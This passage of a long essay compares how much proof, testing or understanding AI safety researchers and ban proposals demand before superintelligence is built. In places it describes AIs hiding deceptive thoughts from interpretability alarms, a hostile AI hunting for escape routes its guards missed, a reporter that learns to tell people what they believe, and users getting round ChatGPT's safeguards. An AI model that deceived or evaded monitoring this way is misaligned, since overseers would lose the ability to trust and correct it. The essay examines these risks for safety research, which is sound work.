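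He gives Newtonian mechanics as an example of a theory that made excellent predictions until people looked outside its range. Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by only about three parts in ten billion for a satellite at 7.8 kilometres per second, but at half the speed of light the true momentum is 15% higher than the formula gives. Before Einstein, the only warnings were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

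Soares says that the theory must work perfectly on the first critical try, which is the closest he comes to a zero-failure standard. But he says this is a reason to give the AI the smallest task that would be enough. The theory then only has to be accurate for that task, even if it is false in general, just as Newton's physics is accurate enough to put a satellite into orbit. His first choice, though, is to stop entirely and look for another route to an advanced future, such as copying human minds into computers.

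### Alchemists, a submersible and space probes

In *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, written for general readers on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI alignment, which lacks an established science, to alchemy. If many alchemists in the year 1100 had proposed half a dozen plans for turning lead into gold, they write, none would have worked. Modern experts can turn tiny amounts of lead into gold because they know atomic physics. Likewise, no plan from doctors who believed in the four humours would have saved a patient from rabies. The number of plans for aligning a superintelligence is therefore poor evidence that one of them will work, since they may all fail because the same knowledge is missing.

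The rabies example only partly supports Yudkowsky and Soares's case. Louis Pasteur first used his rabies vaccine on a patient in 1885, before anyone knew what a virus was. He had the germ theory of disease, which was far better than the four humours, and dogs to experiment on. So he succeeded with partial understanding and a good deal of trial and error. Yudkowsky and Soares would accept the partial understanding more readily than the trial and error, because they think an error with a superintelligence would kill everyone.

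The same page describes *Titan*, a submersible that carried paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*. Its operator, OceanGate, fitted the carbon-fibre hull with sensors meant to give warning before it failed. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the company's director of marine operations, objected that a hull could fail within milliseconds. He refused to authorise crewed tests until someone had scanned *Titan*'s hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. OceanGate didn't recognise this as an emergency and made a few more dives. *Titan* imploded in June 2023, killing everyone aboard.

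Yudkowsky and Soares take OceanGate's failure to show that measurements are useless to people who don't know which readings are dangerous. But Lochridge and other experts knew enough to call the design unsafe, and OceanGate ignored them. It might have done so even with a better theory of carbon fibre. The comparison with AI is more convincing when it comes to investigating a failure afterwards. Engineers could study the wreckage and establish why the hull had failed, but nobody today could reconstruct what a superintelligence had been thinking, even if they survived it.

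People often tell Yudkowsky and Soares that they are asking for something unscientific, because nobody can run the decisive experiment in advance. In their book's online resources, quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong post *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies*, they suggest that these critics talk to people who design space probes. A probe has to work in conditions that its builders can't fully reproduce on the ground, yet engineers sometimes get it right on the first try because they have good tools and strong predictive theories.

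So people meet this kind of demand in at least one field, though that field still has embarrassing failures. NASA's engineers understood gravity perfectly well, but the agency lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If a superintelligence is like a space probe, a mature science is necessary but leaves a substantial risk. People who would accept even odds can live with that risk more easily than people who want none.

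### How much understanding would be enough

Yudkowsky's 2017 dialogue ends with a fairly narrow request to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with something more like the character Coral's statements about passwords. He sketched an argument that a certain training method only ever produces networks with a certain property, and that no network with that property would work out how to kill the programmer. He said even this relied too much on words about what people want to happen, rather than neutral facts. But an argument of this form would concern only one property and one training method, so someone might be able to make it without a general theory of minds.

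Soares asks for more. He hopes for a world where researchers would request a licence to make an AI more capable only when they fully understood it in detail, and could justify both the need for the advance and the claim that it wouldn't be catastrophic. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly describe, on their web page about early warnings, a mature field whose experts know which parts of an AI's thinking to monitor, what the signals mean, and what will change as the AI gets smarter. The textbook from the future that Yudkowsky imagines in *AGI Ruin* might contain less than that, since it only needs to hold simple ideas that work. His example is the switch away from the sigmoid activation function, a practical improvement that researchers could adopt without understanding what their networks had learned.

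In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, also on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a general theory of intelligence is probably possible. They reason that the brains that learned to chip handaxes went on to invent nuclear reactors, so there must be some common pattern behind the two abilities. People already understand all the relevant principles of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because programmers wrote its code by hand. Scientists can also explain fire without predicting which splinter of a log will become the first ember.

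MIRI's authors don't expect a theory of AI to predict everything. Their example is a car's differential, the gears that let its wheels turn at different speeds. A simple model predicts exactly how the gears turn while their teeth interlock. The model doesn't cover worn teeth, but an engineer can easily see where it stops being reliable. This example is probably the best guide to what they mean by understanding, which is making accurate predictions within limits that people know in advance. Still, they say they can only guess what a mature science of AI would look like.

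Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful about present AIs. The machinery behind one behaviour of a large language model might be spread over a thousand places, and there may be no short and complete description of how the model works. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* treats this as an objection to mechanistic interpretability as a whole. It argues that explaining a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a human to grasp may be intractable, and that people can't fully explain their own decisions either. Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the premise, but conclude that scaling something like ChatGPT up to superintelligence would be an extremely bad idea. If this pessimism about language models is right, demanding full understanding of them amounts to rejecting them. The demand wouldn't rule out every possible AI, as the hand-written Deep Blue shows, but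 nobody knows how to write a general intelligence by hand.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to understand trained networks. *The Story So Far*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the field as the science of "reading an AI's mind". Researchers can see every simulated neuron and connection, and which neurons are active when the AI answers a question. They try to work backwards from these to the circuits that produce a behaviour such as dishonesty, hoping to redesign them. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that these researchers are nowhere near the necessary understanding and say so themselves. No engineer can say exactly which mechanisms make an AI invent facts, let alone remove them. The written reasoning that many recent models produce is easier to read, but it can mislead.

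Suppose that the field improved enough to catch a tenth of an AI's deceptive thoughts. If the AI had fifty such thoughts and the alarm caught each one independently, the chance of missing them all would be

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%.

Even a poor alarm would then almost certainly go off eventually, though it would do much worse if the AI had a consistent way of hiding its thoughts. But Yudkowsky and Soares are just as worried about what would happen next. Engineers might train the AI until the alarm stopped, which could teach it to hide the thoughts rather than stop having them. An alarm can give a company a reason to stop, but engineers wouldn't learn from it how to build an AI with better aims. Some researchers who favour more interpretability work see similar limits to it. They want it as one of several defences and don't expect it to make monitoring a superintelligence highly reliable.

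Coral's arithmetic in the second dialogue helps explain why people disagree about how much a partial advance like this matters. She considers a project whose odds are a million to one against. Advice that makes success five times as likely improves them to 200,000 to one, which is still hopeless. The same fivefold improvement in odds would raise a 15% chance of success to 47%. For MacAskill, whose highest estimate of takeover risk is 40%, it would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover from 60% to 88%. So Yudkowsky and Soares can call interpretability helpful and still see no realistic chance of success, while someone with MacAskill's forecast should be delighted by the same result.

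A commenter under *a non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* said it would help if AIs had close to zero failures on tests within their abilities, with almost no lies in their written reasoning, no deleted codebases and no improper refusals. It would also help if researchers could fully explain GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with about 124 million adjustable numbers, which is small by today's standards. The commenter wanted near-zero failure before anyone builds anything more advanced. That is close to what critics accuse pessimists of demanding, though it applies to behaviour that developers can test and correct. Another commenter, on the pessimists' side, warned against this condition because researchers who try to drive a failure rate to zero may mistake a falling number for a solution. The first commenter expected either kind of evidence to make them more hopeful, but probably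 not to change their overall view.

### Aircraft and medicines came before the theory

One objection is that engineers rarely wait for this much understanding. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, when aerodynamic theory was far from mature. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still can't fully explain how they work. By this reasoning, if regulators can approve a medicine whose mechanism nobody knows, an AI company shouldn't have to explain how its AI thinks.

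Soares's defenders reply that the Wrights understood flight much better than anyone understands a language model. The brothers measured the lift of many small wings in a wind tunnel and practised with gliders before adding an engine. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it concedes that measurement and practice can substitute for much of theory. The bigger difference is in the consequences of an error, because early aviators crashed often and the survivors learned from it.

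Medicines are a better test, because drug regulators do accept statistics in place of a mechanism. They can because a trial samples the kind of people who will take the drug. If 3,000 patients take it and none has a certain side effect, the rule of three limits the risk to about 1 in 1,000 for similar patients. Tests of a weaker AI are more like animal experiments, which come before human trials but don't replace them, because they don't sample the stronger AI. In 2006, six volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at a dose 500 times higher. All six suffered organ failure but survived. Drug companies deal with this uncertainty by first giving a small dose to a few people. Yudkowsky and Soares think the first AI able to take over will put everyone, not just a few people, in the position of those volunteers.

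A rough calculation shows why more testing doesn't fix this. Let *t* be the probability that good behaviour in the tests carries over to the stronger AI, and suppose that everyone dies if it doesn't. After *n* tests without a failure, the risk from using the stronger AI once is at most about

*t* × 3/*n* + (1 − *t*).

If *t* is 90%, 30,000 clean tests leave a risk of 10.009%, and a million leave 10.0003%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from doubt about transfer, which can be reduced only by raising *t*. A theory of how AIs change as they grow would raise it. The theory wouldn't have to be certain, because with enough clean tests, a *t* only slightly above one half would meet Yudkowsky's 2022 limit of 50%.

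The disagreement is about how high *t* already is. In the LessWrong discussion, a sceptic of the book's argument pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions isn't enough to predict failure. The reply was that an AI able to take over has an option that the tested AI never had. An alignment researcher answered that there will be many generations of AI before that point, and that people can check at each step whether their methods still work. Those checks would be good evidence about *t* if the last step resembled the earlier ones, but the last step is also the first at which an AI with the wrong aims could expect to win.

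## Researchers who do ask for proof, numerical bounds or no failure at all

Some researchers ask for more than MIRI does, because they don't want human survival to depend on a guess about what an AI will do the first time it could defeat humanity. The charge that pessimists set an impossible standard is at least partly true of them. Paul Christiano uses his rule, which also sounds impossibly strict, to choose research ideas, not to decide whether anyone may run an AI.

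Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. In 2021 he explained that he thinks up a method of training an AI, then looks for a plausible story in which the method produces an AI that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, or if the method would make an AI uncompetitive with ordinary ones, he changes the method or drops it. ARC says on its website that it is unsatisfied with a method if its researchers can see "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down".

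In ARC's 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge", an AI guards a diamond in a vault. People watch through cameras and reward the AI when the diamond looks safe. A thief could fool them by putting a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, and the AI might know this even if the people don't. So the trainers add a "reporter", a part of the AI that answers questions about what the AI knows. They train it on cases where people can check the answers.

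In the failure story, the reporter learns to say what a person watching the cameras would believe. This gives the same answer as reporting what the AI knows in every training case, so training can't separate the two. They differ only when the camera footage is misleading, which is when people most need a truthful answer. One researcher then suggests a repair, such as a penalty on complicated reporters, and another looks for a story in which imitating the person is simpler than reporting what the AI knows.

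Nobody has to show that such a failure is likely. This lets researchers reject many ideas on paper, though ARC admits that they may miss methods that would work because of how real networks are structured. Christiano does drop stories that contradict themselves. He gave up one about an AI that simulates the world in full physical detail, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He still thought a more complicated version of the problem survived.

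He put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. A method that fails this test might still work most of the time. Even if researchers found one that passed, he didn't expect a literal proof of safety. At best he hoped for convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to break the method, followed by a lot of experimental work. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight would come and only experiments would matter, so he wanted researchers to work on theory and experiments at the same time.

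### Several reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* in 2021 after noticing that he had been confusing two reasons for assuming the worst.

One reason is that an AI with bad aims would look for the worst case, and would probably find a trick that ten clever people checking its plans would miss. Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky is basically right about this situation, and that people in it should "search hard for systems which we can strongly argue are infallible".

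Most of the AIs that training could produce may be dangerous. But training isn't designed to produce a dangerous AI, so if half of the likely results are safe, people have a 50% chance of getting a safe one.

For example, if a hostile AI has 1,000 ways to escape and its guards block 990, it will look for one of the other ten, so those gaps can be fatal. But if training is equally likely to produce any of 1,000 AIs, and ten of them are hostile, the chance of getting a hostile one is only 1%, which can be tolerable.

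Shlegeris lists further reasons that don't involve predicting disaster. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, because a method that works under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Christiano's failure stories have much the same purpose. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may still work on unusually bad scenarios, because the work could make the most difference there. Eliminating many unlikely mishaps one by one can also be worthwhile, since with a hundred independent mishaps that each have a 0.1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is almost 10%.

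So people who are told that a scenario is far-fetched should answer differently depending on why they raised it. Someone worried about a hostile AI should reply that the AI will look for far-fetched options. Christiano can agree that the scenario is far-fetched and keep working on it. Critics who read his stories as failures that must be ruled out before AI is used will think he demands perfection, while pessimists who read them as forecasts will overstate the danger.

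### A model, a specification and a verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want safety-critical AIs to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices before they are used. The 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. Above some level of risk or ability, the developer would have to provide evidence that the AI meets the standards. They don't think testing alone can supply that evidence. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

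Their approach has three parts, which are easiest to see in one of their examples, an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA:

- The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen as a result of anything the AI does. Here it relates molecular structures to disease. It doesn't have to describe the whole world, but it should include every effect that matters to the safety requirement.
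- The safety specification says which outcomes are acceptable. The screener must reject sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen.
- The verifier uses the world model to check the AI, or each of its outputs, against the specification. It then produces a certificate that other people can check. In this example it confirms that the risk of harmful use is below a cautious limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues would let the AI itself remain a black box, provided that the verifier can establish that what the AI does is safe. In this respect they ask for less than Soares, who wants researchers to understand the AI in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues do need a world model that people can trust and, ideally, read.

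The guarantee can fall short of a proof that nothing can go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for a human to follow. They consider levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Level 8 includes a search that stops before it has covered every case, as long as there is a formula for how much it has left out. Level 9 includes a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure.

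Any such guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for what this means. Suppose that someone has proved that an AI will meet its specification for *n* steps in the model, and that the model is wrong about the real world with probability at most *ε* at each step. The chance that the AI really meets the specification is then at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

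If *ε* is 1 in 10,000, this comes to about 90% for 1,000 steps and 37% for 10,000. A flawless proof can therefore leave a risk of nearly 10% after 1,000 steps. Reducing that risk to one in a billion would require a model that is wrong at most about once in a trillion steps.

Finding a value for *ε* is also difficult if the AI is looking for the model's mistakes. Dalrymple and colleagues see a similar danger in the specification, because a measure of harm that works well in ordinary life may stop working once a powerful AI searches for plans that score well on it. They suggest monitoring the AI for signs that the world model has failed, keeping a simpler backup system ready, and approving the AI for only a limited time before someone checks it again.

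An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model well enough. The paper gives two good answers: the model can include its own uncertainty, and every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. It also argues that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that reliably work, in which case sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI trying to take over needs accurate predictions along one route, while a verifier needs a model that doesn't miss danger along any route.

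Dalrymple and colleagues set a strict standard for evidence, but they don't require zero risk. They want society to decide how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders to be able to challenge a developer's assumptions. They accept that there may be other ways to get a numerical guarantee, and they want developers to use weaker methods such as testing in the meantime.

### One in 100 million

The paper doesn't give a figure for the acceptable risk, but one of its authors, Stuart Russell, has given one elsewhere. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his pretrial testimony of 2 December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman of OpenAI. Russell said that humanity would accept a risk of extinction "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", comparable to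 the background risk from asteroids.

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he reaches a similar figure by comparison with nuclear power. He argues that if one meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, the limit for extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year.

Extending HSE's criteria to cover extinction gave limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 800 billion per year. Russell's 1 in 100 million is 10,000 times stricter than the first and 8,000 times looser than the second, so it isn't outlandish by the standards of regulators who deal with large accidents.

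His comparisons with the present risk are less consistent. In the 2025 article he calls today's AIs "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". In February 2026, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said the industry was off by "a factor of 10 to 50 million". Dividing a 10–50% chance of extinction by 1 in 100 million gives the second range. The first fits a 10% chance spread over a century, or 0.1% per year. When executives estimate the chance of catastrophe, they usually mean the chance that it ever happens, so comparing their figures with a yearly limit requires choosing a period, though the gap is enormous for any sensible choice.

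Testing could never show that an AI meets Russell's limit, because by the rule of three that would take about 300 million years without an extinction. A developer would have to argue from the design instead, as aircraft makers do. But Russell said in his testimony that it was very hard to put any reliable number on the risk, partly because people don't understand how these systems work. For now, his standard would stop anyone from building an AI that might plausibly cause extinction, and he seems content with that. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (September 2026), he called for "absolute non-negotiable preconditions" for releasing an AI. He compared them to a barrier across a track, which a developer could cross only by demonstrating that the system was safe, as makers of aeroplanes and medicines must.

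Russell has also used stronger language, writing in a statement on US Senator Chuck Schumer's website that achieving AGI would present catastrophic risks because people don't know how to ensure "with absolute certainty" that it stays safe. Taken literally, that is a zero-failure standard, and it contradicts his own figure. The figure is probably the better guide to his view, since he has repeated it and derived it in more than one way. But critics can reasonably take talk of absolute certainty literally.

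### Proof as the only path

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. They want every powerful program to carry a proof that it obeys its specification, and chips that won't run a program without one.

The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. One program that checks mathematical proofs is only 300 lines long. Even a superintelligence can't produce a valid proof of something false, so an untrusted AI could write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, as long as it didn't write the checker.

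Tegmark and Omohundro expect most of these programs wouldn't be neural networks, because a language model's inner workings are too messy to verify easily. A neural network would learn a task, and AI tools would then turn what the network had learned into ordinary code. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that an AI may need to reach AGI before it can turn its own knowledge into code, which could be too late. They also propose having a separate AI analyze the network's inner workings.

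The same controls would apply to drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories. If terrorists wanted to spread a deadly virus, the AI they asked for a design would not supply one unless it could prove the design safe for humans. The DNA synthesiser and the drones would each not operate without a proof of their own.

Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that only proof is enough starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, the result in logic that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since a computer has a finite number of possible states, they reason that if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it. A powerful AGI might find that way, and will use it if the AGI is malicious or controlled by a malicious person.

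This is sound but limited, because a proof of safety can exist without anyone having found it. A device with just 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could check them one by one. A short proof might exist, but the theorem doesn't help anyone find it, and the device may be safe even if the search fails.

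Tegmark and Omohundro would reply that "may still be safe" isn't good enough against a superintelligent opponent that can fake evidence and manipulate beliefs. They say that people who favour other approaches "owe a detailed explanation of how they guarantee success". That demand is very close to what Hanson accuses "doomers" of wanting. They also ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The larger sum is nearly half of the world's economic output in 2023.

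Two details make Tegmark and Omohundro's demand for proof less absolute than it sounds. First, they compare their plan to drug approval, where a company must "prove" to officials that a drug is safe. But drug companies do this with statistics from clinical trials, the sort of evidence that Tegmark and Omohundro reject for AGI. Second, in their list of research problems, they ask for ways to prove that "undesirable outcomes have probabilities below specified limits". Such a proof would be certain but would leave a known amount of risk. Both men also co-authored the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues a year later.

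### How far a proof reaches

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that provably safe AGI is feasible. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, quotes two of his reasons. A proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. And any AGI that could be proven safe would probably need an impossible amount of computing power.

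Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer about physics. Current theories seem completely accurate under some conditions, and a specification can require the AI to stay within those conditions. Quantum gravity, for example, appears not to affect today's computers.

They concede, though, that perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which scientists have to learn from experiments. So a proof that a new molecule is harmless is only as reliable as its assumptions about biology. More computing power or a better theorem prover wouldn't supply the missing facts.

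Human behaviour is even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of it could be both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest listing a wide range of things a person might do and proving that the AI is safe in every case. This could work for a lift or a drone. But widening the range also restricts what the AI can do, and a chatbot that had to be harmless to every possible reader might be able to say very little.

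Dalrymple and colleagues also know about hardware attacks such as rowhammer, which MIRI's authors cite against requiring proof. One of their proposals is to start with simple parts, such as sensors and memory devices, and prove from physics that each part works and reveals any tampering. Engineers would then combine the parts into larger systems. Tegmark and Omohundro would like proofs that a device can detect "*every* physically possible attack". No demand described so far is broader, and this one goes well beyond the aviation rules, which exclude sabotage.

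The effort needed to produce proofs used to be another serious objection. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon make such work routine. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, Russell says AIs are "already better mathematicians than all the math professors". If he is even roughly right, finding proofs is becoming the easier part of the plan. People would still have to decide what to prove, and Tegmark and Omohundro put off the question of how to write "don't drive humanity extinct" as a formal requirement.

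The more modest uses don't depend on answering that question. Engineers can state precisely that nobody may log in to a computer without the right credentials, or that a chip must stop working outside a certain area. Dalrymple and colleagues say such results would be valuable even if their most ambitious proposals failed. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked when the paper appeared, has funded research on the approach through its Safeguarded AI programme.

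### Never one fatal error

Yampolskiy is the strictest of these researchers. He argues that people would have to keep a superintelligence under control indefinitely, so it could never make even one fatal error. He also argues in *On Controllability of AI* that even if someone built a safe system, nobody could prove it was safe. Russell similarly asks how people could keep power "forever" over entities more powerful than themselves, though he says only that a good answer seems extraordinarily difficult to find.

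Arithmetic gives Yampolskiy's argument much of its force. If the risk of a fatal error is *r* every year, the chance of surviving *t* years is

(1 − *r*)ᵗ.

For any constant *r* above zero, this falls towards zero as the years go by. A risk of 1% per year leaves about a 37% chance of surviving a century. But the result changes if the risk falls over time:

| Risk of a fatal error | Survival after 100 years | Survival after 1,000 years | Survival in the very long run |
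| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | Approaches zero |
| 0.1% every year | 90% | 37% | Approaches zero |
| 1 in 100 million every year | 99.9999% | 99.999% | Approaches zero |
| 1% in the first year, halving every ten years | 86% | 86% | 86% |

In the last row, the yearly risks add up to only about 15%, however long people wait. People have some chance of surviving forever if the yearly risks are each below 100% and add up to a finite total. The total isn't finite if the risk falls too slowly. For example, if the risk is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the total grows without limit and the chance of survival approaches zero, though after a million years it would still be about 87%.

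So how much a constant risk matters over time depends on its size. At Russell's limit, people would have an even chance of lasting another 69 million years. Compounding also applies to any other danger that never goes away, including nuclear war. A worldwide ban on superintelligence with a 1% chance of failing each year would have the same 37% chance of lasting a century. Refusing to build the machine would therefore improve the long-run odds only if it made the yearly risk smaller.

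The most important question is whether the risk from a superintelligence would fall over time. It might if the main danger is the one Yudkowsky describes, that the AI has the wrong aims from the start. Anyone who survived the beginning could then expect to go on surviving, as long as the AI's good aims never changed. The risk might stay high or rise if AIs keep rewriting themselves, or if companies keep building new ones, each of which might have the wrong aims. Yampolskiy's argument depends on the risk staying high or rising, and the compounding formula can't show that it will.

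Yampolskiy's standard is the clearest case of what the critics describe. It allows no fatal error over an unlimited time, and he thinks nobody could prove that a system meets it. He presents it as a reason not to build superintelligence rather than as a test that a careful company might pass.

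## Conditions for ending a ban on superintelligence

The best-known campaigns for a ban on superintelligence want it to last until a stated condition is met, so how strict the ban is depends on that condition. If it ended once a regulator had accepted a safety case, it would be close to ordinary licensing, whereas a ban that lasted until nobody had any doubts would probably be permanent.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank whose president is Tegmark, organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. FLI also organised the 2023 petition for a six-month moratorium that Hanson opposed. That moratorium could have ended on a set date, but the Statement has no end date. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence to last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". They also require public buy-in, meaning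 that people strongly support going ahead.

Hardin's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), which FLI's website dates to several months after the Statement, lists an unusual mix of signatories. They include Bengio and fellow neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. A retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, an adviser to the Pope on AI, five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry also signed.

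The Statement's signatories disagree about what it demands. Russell says in the press release that it isn't a ban "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Tegmark says experts want to ban superintelligence. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design AIs that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people", whether through wrong aims or malicious use. Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power that people could neither understand nor control. On Russell's reading, a careful developer might one day meet the condition for ending the ban. Bengio's reading is close to a zero-failure standard, and on Fry's, nobody could meet the condition. The critics' charge is therefore fair to some signatories but not others, and the Statement is too short to show whose reading is correct.

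The word "will" also makes the condition stricter than it looks, because scientists would have to trust the builder as well as the method. They might agree that someone could build a superintelligence safely and still doubt that the company in the lead would do so.

MIRI's essay *The Problem* (2025) sets a narrower condition, that nobody should build superintelligence until, at minimum, there is a scientific consensus that people can do so "without destroying ourselves". This condition concerns only survival, whereas the FLI press release also mentions the loss of jobs, civil liberties and dignity. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would delay superintelligence until "the international community is confident" that people can control it and have the necessary laws in place. These conditions mostly specify who decides, and none includes a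 probability or specifies what evidence would count.

### A treaty without a technical test

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team propose a ban through a treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit anyone from training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Inspectors would have to approve training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored building. Governments would also stop research that makes general AIs more capable. People could keep using existing AIs.

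The treaty has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues expect a halt of potentially decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough, and they want a treaty that allows a long halt even if world leaders later decide on a shorter one. They suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions might include:

- a strong field of alignment research that has been solving related problems for years
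- an established consensus that methods for aligning a superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology
- an AI development project that the whole world can monitor and that proceeds with due caution

They say the details are open to debate, and that leaders may want to add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. There is no technical test. No score, failure rate or proof would entitle anyone to start again. The suggested conditions also appear only in the explanation that accompanies the treaty. The articles on revision and duration don't mention them, and only settle who may change what:

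| Decision | Who can take it | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a training limit in an emergency | The head of the treaty's technical body | Lapses after 30 days unless the US and China both approve |
| Allow an exception, for example for medical AI or safety evaluations | The technical body | Either the US or China can veto it |
| Amend the treaty, which includes ending the ban | The US and China, by consensus | Other countries can only make recommendations |
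| Leave the treaty | Any country, with 12 months' notice | It must first give up its large chip clusters, and others may still use force if it works towards superintelligence |

A conference would review the treaty every three years but could not end the ban. If the US and China admitted other countries to their council, each new member would also get a veto.

Under these rules, the two governments could lift the ban over the objections of most scientists, or keep it even if every scientist wanted it lifted. Scher and colleagues see the requirement that both governments agree as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the rules. It offers some protection, because a government that wanted to race ahead would need its main rival's agreement. But it wouldn't help if both wanted to race, and the treaty has no scientific condition that would stop them.

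Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but they don't say how much risk they would tolerate. They point out that regulators take strict measures against dangers hundreds of times less likely, which suggests a limit below 0.1%. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty opens with the forecast that catastrophe is the most likely outcome of building superintelligence with present methods. Arguing from 10% widens the treaty's appeal, because someone who thinks that forecast far too gloomy could still find a 10% risk too high.

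### Counting the scientists

A survey would be the simplest way to look for a consensus, but the result would depend on the risk threshold in the question. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AIs came to outperform people at every task. Most respondents therefore already put the risk below 10%, but probably few would have put it below Russell's figure of 1 in 100 million per year.

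Even with a number in the question, officials would have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose that a hundred experts assess a proposed AI. Ninety put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, and ten put it at 50%. The median estimate is 1 in 10,000, but the average is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 5%,

which is 500 times higher. An official who counts heads would see a broad consensus that the AI is fairly safe. An official who thinks the ten dissenters might be right would see a one in twenty chance of disaster. And if all hundred experts had put the risk at 5%, they would agree perfectly without having said whether 5% is safe.

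An expert panel could discuss the evidence and not just vote on it, but its rules would matter a great deal. Suppose that an AI really is safe enough, and that each of twenty panel members has a 5% chance of objecting anyway, independently of the others. All twenty approve with probability

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

A unanimity rule would therefore reject this safe AI nearly two-thirds of the time. Allowing up to four objections would raise its chance of approval to 99.7%, but would also make it easier to approve a dangerous AI. It is doubtful that the experts would judge a dangerous AI independently. Experts who trained in the same laboratories and rely on the same tests will tend to miss the same problems, so twenty approvals may be little better evidence of safety than one.

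A fairly small number of determined people could block a broad consensus. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. If a broad consensus means 80% agreement, just over 1,000 people could block it among the technical staff, and just over 14,000 among the conference attendees. Employees can organise on the smaller of those scales. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signatures from AI companies on an open letter of July 2026, though some signatories may not be technical staff. Excluding company staff would remove many of the people who know the systems best, but relying on them would let the industry judge its own product.

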